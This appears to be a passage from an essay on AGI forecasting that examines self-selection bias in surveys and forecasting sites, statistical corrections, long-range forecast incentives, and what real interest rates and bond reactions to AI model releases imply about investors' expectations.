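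No one can build a track record of predicting human extinction. Forecasters can show that they are good at predicting events that might lead to it, such as an AI evading its controls, but they could predict those events correctly and still misjudge whether extinction would follow. The tournament's experts predicted test scores better than its superforecasters did. But the two groups disagreed about extinction because they disagreed about how the world would respond to capable AI, and test scores don't measure that response.

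Famous forecasting records are also somewhat weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because forecasters become famous after they turn out to be right. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents. It deserves credit, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers now remember the one who did best. The AI Digest survey and the tournament avoid this problem because their organisers recorded all participants' forecasts in advance.

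### Technical trends and politics

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, published on 1 December, Nardo (2026) argued that even a deserved reputation for accuracy may not last. ("Alpha" is an investor's word for an advantage over the market.) Forecasters in the AI safety community built their reputations when the main question was how fast the technology would improve. They did well by taking graphs of exponential growth seriously when the implications sounded like science fiction. According to Nardo, what happens next will increasingly depend on politics, the economy and culture, and no graph shows how the US and China will negotiate or how voters will react to losing their jobs.

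Nardo cites what Kokotajlo's forecasts got right and wrong. The 2021 essay was right about chatbots, agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. It wrongly predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, and Kokotajlo has said he was probably also wrong about AI changing people's political views. *AI 2027* forecast that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power together under central direction by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

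The AI Digest survey supports this argument, since the volunteers forecast benchmarks much better than revenue or public opinion. The success of simple extrapolation in the tournament also supports it, because extrapolation works only where there is a trend. But the division between technology and everything else is not strict. One of the successes that Nardo credits to the 2021 essay is an economic forecast, that AI would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million. And on Cybench, a purely technical question, the volunteers were wrong partly because they misjudged what companies would choose to publish.

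Nardo also says forecasts have become vaguer. The 2021 essay took one person a weekend and described a single future five years away. *AI 2027* took a team several months and covered only the next two years, but gave wide ranges of dates. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. Wide ranges can also reflect honesty, but they make a forecast harder to score.

Politics already affects forecasts of AGI itself. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development much, and they published the forecast partly to persuade companies and governments to slow it. If they succeed, AI will not replace researchers in 2027, and their forecast would get the same Brier score as if it had been mistaken.

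## Can the effect of self-selection be reduced or corrected?

It may be decades before AGI forecasts can be checked. Until then, anyone worried about self-selection can change who answers, adjust the answers afterwards, or look at what people do with their money.

### Random invitations and follow-up

AI Impacts emails every researcher on its list instead of relying on word of mouth, which could favour people with friends in AI safety. Researchers can still ignore the email, so to get more replies AI Impacts offers payment, announces the survey in advance and sends many reminders.

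Payment should attract people who don't care about the subject, but it may not have much effect on AI researchers. One critic of the 2023 survey suggested inviting about 4,000 people at random and paying them $100 each. An organiser replied that they had tried paying $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. The drop may have been due to chance.

The critic's idea of a smaller sample is still good. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys of more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A team with fewer people to reach can telephone them. The worst-case bounds on any share are 85 percentage points apart if 15% of people answer, but 40 points apart if 60% answer, which is the rate some leading medical journals ask for.

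Researchers can also follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose they invite 1,000 people and 150 reply, and 60% of those 150 expect AGI by 2040. The researchers then choose 100 of the other 850 at random and keep contacting them until 80 have answered, and 40% of those 80 expect AGI by 2040. The combined estimate is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 40%, or 43%. This assumes that the 20 people who still don't answer are like the 80 who eventually did. If those 20 could have given any answer, the share could be anywhere from 36% to 53%, before sampling error. Without the follow-up, the range would be 9% to 94%.

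Metaculus can't randomly sample the whole informed public, because nobody has a list of the people who might have joined. It could choose existing members at random and ask them to forecast AGI, which would reduce the bias from people choosing their own questions. Recruited panels can require every member to answer every question. That would avoid cases like the question on explosive growth, which only five of the Persuasion Tournament's AI experts chose to answer. But long questionnaires tire people and force them to guess about subjects they don't know. AI Impacts avoids this by giving each question to a random share of respondents.

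### Reweighting the answers

If a group has too few members of some kind, researchers can give more weight to the answers of those it does have. Women were about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited and were 66% as likely to respond as the average person invited. If their average estimate of some risk were five percentage points lower than men's, correcting for their lower response rate would reduce the overall average by less than 0.2 points.

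Reweighting works only for traits that have been measured. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers work in industry and 1,000 in universities, and half of each group expects AGI before 2040. University researchers are twice as likely as industry researchers to join a forecasting site. Within both groups, people who expect AGI before 2040 are twice as likely to join as the others. Reweighting by sector would correct the excess of university researchers, but two-thirds of the reweighted sample would still expect AGI before 2040, compared with half of all the researchers.

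| | Industry | Universities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who expect AGI before 2040 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Other members | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Share of members who expect it before 2040 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A statistician can correct for the shortage of industry researchers by counting each of them twice. This gives the site the right mix of employers, but the weighted share of its members who expect AGI before 2040 is still 67%, compared with 50% of all researchers.

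Reweighting can even make the error larger. Suppose that 70% of industry researchers and 30% of university researchers expect AGI before 2040, and everyone joins at the same rates as before. The true share is still 50%, and the site's unadjusted share is 60%. Counting industry researchers more heavily raises the site's share to 64%, because the shortage of industry researchers had been offsetting part of the bias towards early dates.

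To correct for prior opinion, a statistician would need to know what the forecasting site's members thought before they joined and how common each opinion is among all researchers. A survey good enough to measure how common each opinion is would make the site's average largely unnecessary.

### Weighting by track record

Another approach is to give more weight to people who have forecast well, whatever their reasons for joining. Metaculus does this in one of its forecasts, which scored somewhat better on AI questions than the ordinary community prediction. But if nearly everyone in a group leans the same way, giving more weight to its best forecasters will not remove the lean.

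The result also depends on which forecasting record is used. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have given a good forecast.

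Weighting forecasters by their record on geopolitical questions would favour superforecasters, while weighting them by their recent record on AI could favour executives with a financial interest in early dates. The recent AI record also favours people who always expect fast progress, because it covers eighteen months of fast progress and doesn't yet include a slow period. Those people would look much worse after one.

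Short-range questions give quick feedback, but a good record on them is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2050. A record of long-range forecasts would be better evidence, but it takes too long to build. Someone who makes 20-year forecasts at 30 gets her first results at 50.

### Rewards that don't wait for the outcome

The Persuasion Tournament's organisers rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting other people's forecasts. In the purest version of this method, organisers put skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she believes the others are capable and trying to find the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth. She therefore has a reason to research the question, and she loses money if she exaggerates to alarm or reassure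 the public.

The incentive fails when a forecaster believes she knows something the others don't. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. The penalty is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between her answer and that median. If she is right about the other group, she loses 64 points by answering 10% and none by answering 2%, so she does best by hiding her own estimate. People may also converge on a famous number, such as the Metaculus forecast, because each expects the others to use it.

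This kind of scoring doesn't change who takes part. If both groups come from circles that expect AGI soon, their members can get the top score by predicting each other's early dates. Organisers could ask participants to predict the views of a group recruited differently, but participants would then be guessing what strangers believe. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

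### The interest-rate argument

Most bond investors entered the market for reasons other than an interest in AI, and they lose money if they misjudge the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore looked at real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, for signs of what investors expect from transformative AI. Such AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

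1. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, or dead.
2. When people save less, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates.
3. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or, if it went wrong, kill them.
4. If investors expected it soon, long-term real interest rates would be very high.
5. At the end of 2022 they were low, at 1.6% on 30-year US government bonds.

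Either transformative AI was probably not coming within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong.

A standard formula in economics, *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, gives the size of the effect. The real interest rate is *r*, *ρ* measures how much people discount the future (including for the risk of death), *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time, and *g* is economic growth. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, so the real rate is 3% if the economy grows 2% a year and 31% if it grows 30%, their benchmark for transformative AI.

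Some evidence supports both parts of the mechanism. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same three researchers, used data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. The evidence that the risk of death affects saving is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. It is much less certain that an abstract risk to all of humanity changes saving in the same way.

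The 31% figure also depends on everyone being sure of what will happen. Suppose a bond's payment, due in *h* years, has a probability *p* of being worthless to its owner when it arrives, because she is dead or because everybody has all they want. Investors would then pay 1 − *p* times as much for the bond, which adds −ln(1 − *p*)/*h* to its annual yield. A 50% chance within ten years adds about 6.9 percentage points to the ten-year rate, but the same chance within 30 years adds only about 2.3 points to the 30-year rate. Low rates are therefore much better evidence against transformation in the 2030s than against transformation in the 2050s.

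The ten-year US real rate has risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Even if AI caused the whole rise, the added chance of such an extreme outcome within ten years would be only about 12% by the formula above. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that 30-year real rates were the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what they would be if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He adds that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%.

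This limits how strongly bond prices can count as evidence against Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus forecasters expect AGI around 2030, but they expect the world economy to be growing by only 7.4% a year five years later. If American growth climbed steadily from 2% in 2030 to 7.4% in 2035 and stayed there, it would average about 4% over the ten years to 2036. The ten-year real rate would then be about two percentage points higher than with steady growth of 2%, instead of 28. Other influences on interest rates could easily hide a two-point difference.

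### What happened to bonds when AI improved

Later studies cast doubt on whether good news about AI raises interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates when leading companies released new models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier. Investors and Metaculus users therefore seem to respond to some of the same news, which gives some support to the changes in the site's forecasts over time, though not to the dates themselves.

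In the simplest economic model, the falls in yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Neither is an obvious response to a better AI model, and the falls have other possible explanations. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* points out that faster growth raises the US government's tax revenue far more than its spending. Good news about AI may therefore make US government debt safer, and investors would then accept a lower yield. AI may also enrich wealthy people who save much of what they earn, and their extra saving could lower yields too.

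Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects to the theory itself. If AI makes new and much better things available, a dollar may buy more happiness in the future than it does now, which gives people a reason to save more. By contrast, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households competing for wealth before AI arrives and finds that this competition could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough.

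In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The overall effect of AI news may therefore be smaller than the effect of closed-model releases alone. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimated the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. It rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from its low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, but fell by a total of 0.28 points in the three-day periods around AI releases.

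Analysts also disagree about the rise in yields during 2026. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. AI companies can also raise rates by borrowing to build data centres, even if their lenders doubt that AGI is near.

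Bond prices are useful because they reflect the views of many people who would never join a forecasting site. They are good evidence that investors as a whole do not expect 30% growth within a few years. But economists can't infer a date for AGI from bond yields while they disagree about whether progress in AI raises or lowers them.

### AI forecasters

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in 2026, forecasting programs built on language models caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A program doesn't choose whether to join a panel and has no career in AI safety to protect. Researchers can also give it every question, including those that bored or sceptical people would skip.

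Self-selection can still affect a program's forecasts through its training text. People who expect AGI soon write more about it than people who expect it in a century, as AI Impacts observed. A program that searches the internet may also find the Metaculus date for AGI and repeat it in different words. Running the program a thousand times would not help, because every copy learned from the same text. Researchers could test for this by comparing the program's forecasts with and without access to other people's AGI dates.

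So far, the programs' known error about AI has been in the opposite direction. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

Success in forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions scored so far on ForecastBench, a leading test of how well AI systems forecast, are mostly short-range and have plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI systems, but nobody can yet score the longer-range questions.

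Many questions about AI risk are also conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives by 2035. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that programs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the programs were probably improving but still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A program might forecast that catastrophe is more likely if governments slow AI down, either because slowing down is dangerous or because governments would do it only after something alarming had happened. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is testing programs on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. They can't do this in the real world, so good results in the game would be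 only indirect evidence about forecasts of AI.

### Combining an early forecast with a late one

A reader who cannot remove the bias from two conflicting forecasts can still work out how much her conclusion depends on it. Suppose volunteers on a website give a median of 2032 for AGI, and a recruited panel asked exactly the same question gives 2048. The gap is realistic, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts central estimates in the 2030s, from prediction markets and models based on computing power, with 2047 from AI Impacts' survey.

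The reader might assume that the volunteers know no more than the panel and joined because they already leaned towards early dates. She might then guess that their median is ten years too early. (In the earlier invented example of a forecasting site, Meng's formula gives an error of about that size if the correlation between joining and forecast year is −0.09.) If she instead assumes that the volunteers give earlier dates because they follow AI more closely, she would not adjust their date and would give it twice as much weight as the panel's.

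| | Volunteers lean early | Volunteers know more |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' date after correction | 2042 | 2032 |
| Panel's date | 2048 | 2048 |
| Weight on volunteers | one half | two thirds |
| Combined date | 2045 | about 2037 |

The same two forecasts give dates eight years apart. The result also depends on her guess about the size of the bias. Under the first assumption, adding two years to the correction makes the combined date one year later. If she thinks the two assumptions are equally likely, she could settle on 2041, but she should treat the eight-year gap as uncertainty on top of the ranges that the volunteers and the panel gave.

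She can also watch how the dates change. If the panel's members give earlier dates after a year of studying AI, while the volunteers' date stays the same, she has more reason to think that the volunteers knew something the panel didn't. If the volunteers instead predict every year that AGI is six years away, she should make a larger correction.
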